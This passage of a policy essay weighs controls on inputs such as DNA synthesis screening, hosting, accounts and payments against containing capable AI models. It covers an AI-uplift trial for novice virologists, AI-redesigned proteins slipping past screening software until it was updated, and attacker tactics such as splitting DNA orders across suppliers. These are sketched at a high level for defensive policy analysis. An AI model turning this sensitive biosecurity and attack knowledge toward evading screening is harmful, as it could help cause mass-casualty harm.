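The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

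Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even some harm. They had not planned this analysis, and the trial was too small for such a difficult sequence of tasks. They had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

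The trial is better evidence about why novices struggled. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could avoid those mistakes, but it might still be poor at teaching someone to handle cells without contaminating them.

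These results don't show how much the models of 2026 would help. Participants got the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in its final weeks, about eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since models, specialised biology tools and people's skill at using AI are all improving. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. The trial shows that such scores can overstate how much AI helps a novice, but it doesn't show how large the overstatement is today.

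The researchers also provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the tasks. They therefore tested whether novices had the skill to do the work, but not whether they could obtain the supplies. Lack of skill did not stop everyone, since nine novices completed the core sequence. Governments can hardly restrict these skills, which universities teach to thousands of students every year, but they have a better chance of controlling DNA.

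### Who checks an order for DNA

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA by sending a company a file with the sequence to build. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz) calls synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical DNA.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how a DNA supplier checks orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common procedure. Gammack calls this largely an honour system, in which a company that skips the checks can win orders from one that does them.

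There is no good measure of how many suppliers take part. The consortium has estimated that its own members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, but the number of companies matters more because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

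A simple calculation shows why the last few suppliers matter. Suppose an attacker chooses suppliers at random and can try again after a refusal.

| Suppliers that screen | Dangerous orders they recognise | Orders stopped | Average number of orders until one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 97% | 96% | 25 |

If the first refusal brings a visit from the police, the attacker gets only one attempt, with a 28% chance of success in the second row and 4% in the third. Suppliers therefore have to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Attackers have a much better chance if they know which suppliers don't check, so Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave would-be attackers uncertain about this.

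Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so someone can split a dangerous design into parts that look harmless separately and order them from different suppliers. Better screening within one company cannot fully solve this problem.

### How AI got past the screening, and the repair

AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar while its function may stay the same. Screening software that checks for similarity to known threats can miss the new version. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to produce such variants and ran them through screening software, which missed thousands of them.

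The researchers then worked with the industry to improve the software before publishing. According to the trade publication GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The sequences were computer predictions that nobody had tested in a laboratory, so some of those that got through might not have worked as toxins.

This was a success for control at a choke point, because updating a few widely used programs improved screening at many suppliers. Nobody could have updated thousands of downloaded copies of a protein-design model in the same way. But the researchers started from proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers recognising new, potentially dangerous proteins a significant future challenge. A database of known threats may contain nothing to compare them with.

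### The rules in America, Britain and the European Union

The United States issued its first DNA screening policy with verification and penalties on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a minimum length, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the US standards agency, will set the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

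The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both covered customers and private ones may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to. The policy also gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteeing funding, and a future administration could revise the policy.

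Congress is considering bills that would close this gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes one from January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene-synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for screening to be required by law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. The manufacturers' support is harder to dismiss because they would have to do the screening, while AI companies have an obvious interest in placing the burden on another industry.

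Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that ministers were considering legislation in August 2026.

The European Union doesn't require screening either. The European Commission proposed a requirement in its Biotech Act in December 2025, but full negotiations on the main proposal had not begun by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.

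RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies for Europe over ten years. It estimates average yearly net benefits of €193 million from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from a condition on EU research funding (the American approach), and €4.6 billion from a law that covers everyone. The law's estimated net benefit is highest partly because near-universal screening forces a determined attacker to make more attempts and deters casual attackers.

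The exact sums may be unreliable because they depend on guesses about very rare disasters and because Sentinel Bio, which promotes screening, helped pay for the research. The costs of screening are easier to estimate. The model includes €100 to investigate each flagged order, and some companies say they can check a customer for $20.

### What a hacker needs

A hacker needs little more than a computer, an internet connection and a vulnerable target. Hacking has no equivalent of ordering DNA, but attackers use some services that companies can withhold. The next table applies the four conditions to these services and to the two biological inputs.

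| Input | Do attackers need it? | Can they replace it? | Who supplies it? | Does AI make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | For some routes | With difficulty | A limited number of companies | Not directly |
| Laboratory skill | Yes | By recruiting a trained person | Universities and employers everywhere | Perhaps |
| Hosting | Usually | Easily | Thousands of companies, and owners of hacked machines | No |
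| Online accounts | Often | Easily | A few large companies, and many resellers | Yes, because AI can help create false identities |
| Payment | For extortion and fraud, but not for spying | With some effort | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | No |
| Computing power | Yes | By using a smaller model | A few chip makers, many cloud companies | Yes, as models become more efficient |

Hosting companies can shut down the servers that attackers use to control hacked machines or publish stolen files. But attackers can move to other companies, some of which ignore complaints, or use machines they have already hacked. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized servers belonging to the extortion gang LockBit. The gang had a new site within a week, although the operation damaged its reputation among other criminals.

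Companies can also close the accounts that attackers use for AI models, email and cloud services. This catches careless attackers and provides evidence for investigators. But an attacker who runs a downloaded model doesn't need an AI account, and resellers quickly replace banned accounts, as Anthropic's experience with distillation showed.

Payment is the most promising of these choke points, though controlling it hinders only criminals who want money, not spies who want the victim's files. In 2011 a group led by Kirill Levchenko bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, imitation goods and software in the study, so pressure on those banks could do more than closing thousands of websites. Extortion gangs now mostly demand cryptocurrency, which they usually have to exchange for ordinary money.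 American investigators recovered about half of the ransom that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021.

Large-scale computing power is a choke point only for the most ambitious attacks. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its search for flaws in Linux, and a cloud company could reasonably ask who wants to run a search of that size. A single intrusion needs far less computing power. The planning for one of Vapor Panda's break-ins cost perhaps $17, and no cloud company can investigate every customer who spends that much.

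### Making targets harder to attack

A hacker can supply everything an attack needs except a weakness in the target, which the target's owner or software supplier can often remove. Removing it works against every attacker, whichever model, server or currency they use, including those who use no AI.

Besides repairing known flaws, developers can write new software in programming languages that prevent the most common mistakes in handling memory. Google did this for much of the new code in its Android operating system, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from such mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Organisations can also require a physical key for logging in, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in, and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. Defenders can take these measures without knowing which flaw a model will find next.

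A few software companies can protect millions of customers by making such measures the default, which gives hardening some of the advantages of a choke point. They can't do this for software a hospital wrote for itself, or for a machine that no longer receives updates. Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying security experts to find flaws in other systems as well as technology companies' products, and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids.

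Hardening can also redirect an attack without preventing it. An extortionist who fails to break into one company may try another. Hardening therefore protects most against attackers who want a specific target, such as a particular power station, because they can't switch to another.

### When the inputs get cheaper too

The formula at the start holds I constant, but biological inputs have become cheaper too. The price of a made-to-order gene has fallen from several dollars per letter of DNA around 2000 to less than ten cents. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for hands-on skill by letting customers send instructions for a machine to carry out.

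Screening can still work when prices fall, because a supplier can check a cheap order as easily as an expensive one. Cheap inputs undermine screening mainly when they let an attacker do without the supplier.

Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, could make controlling a few large companies matter less, because each machine could become a separate source of DNA. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that someone who owns one can go from an AI-generated design to a protein with no gatekeeper.

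Under the new American policy, a certified synthesizer must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This could work for new machines, since few companies make them, but it doesn't cover those already in laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. Skilled owners might also try to disable the controls, and a machine that rarely connects to the internet may miss updates like the one that followed Wittmann and colleagues' tests.

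Attackers can also buy abroad. The Star notes that British rules will have limited effect unless other major centres of gene synthesis act too. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States may adopt American standards without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters but not for small suppliers that sell only at home.

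The hardest harms to contain are those that need no scarce input. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher quoted by 王, warns that there are many ways to alter DNA without building it from scratch, so screening leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Outside biology, someone needs only a model and some information about the victims to defraud pensioners or make a fake intimate picture.

### How far this can replace containment of the model

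In biology, controls on inputs could eventually prevent many of the attacks that people now expect controls on models to prevent. They would be most effective against individuals and small groups, who depend on commercial suppliers and have the least skill. They would do little to stop a state with its own laboratories, although a state with skilled scientists also gains less from a model's advice. Even against small groups, screening is not enough on its own, because other routes exist and a single missed order could be disastrous. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

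These controls are not ready either. The American rules will not be fully in force before October 2027, and they do not cover private buyers. Until screening is close to universal, there is a strong case for withholding the weights of any model that could reliably guide a novice, or for filtering the most dangerous biology out of its training data. A delay of a year or two would be more useful in biology if governments used the time to pass screening laws and replace old synthesizers.

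Controlling the materials and services that hackers use cannot replace containing the model, because attackers can find substitutes for almost everything except a vulnerable target. Pressure on payments can reduce extortion, and account bans can stop some amateurs, but neither would protect a ministry from a foreign intelligence service. Once a capable hacking model is public, most of the protection has to come from the people who write software and run networks.

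Fraud and fake images require even fewer materials or services that could be controlled beforehand. Banks can delay suspicious transfers and websites can remove abusive pictures, which limits the damage but does not make the tools harder to get.
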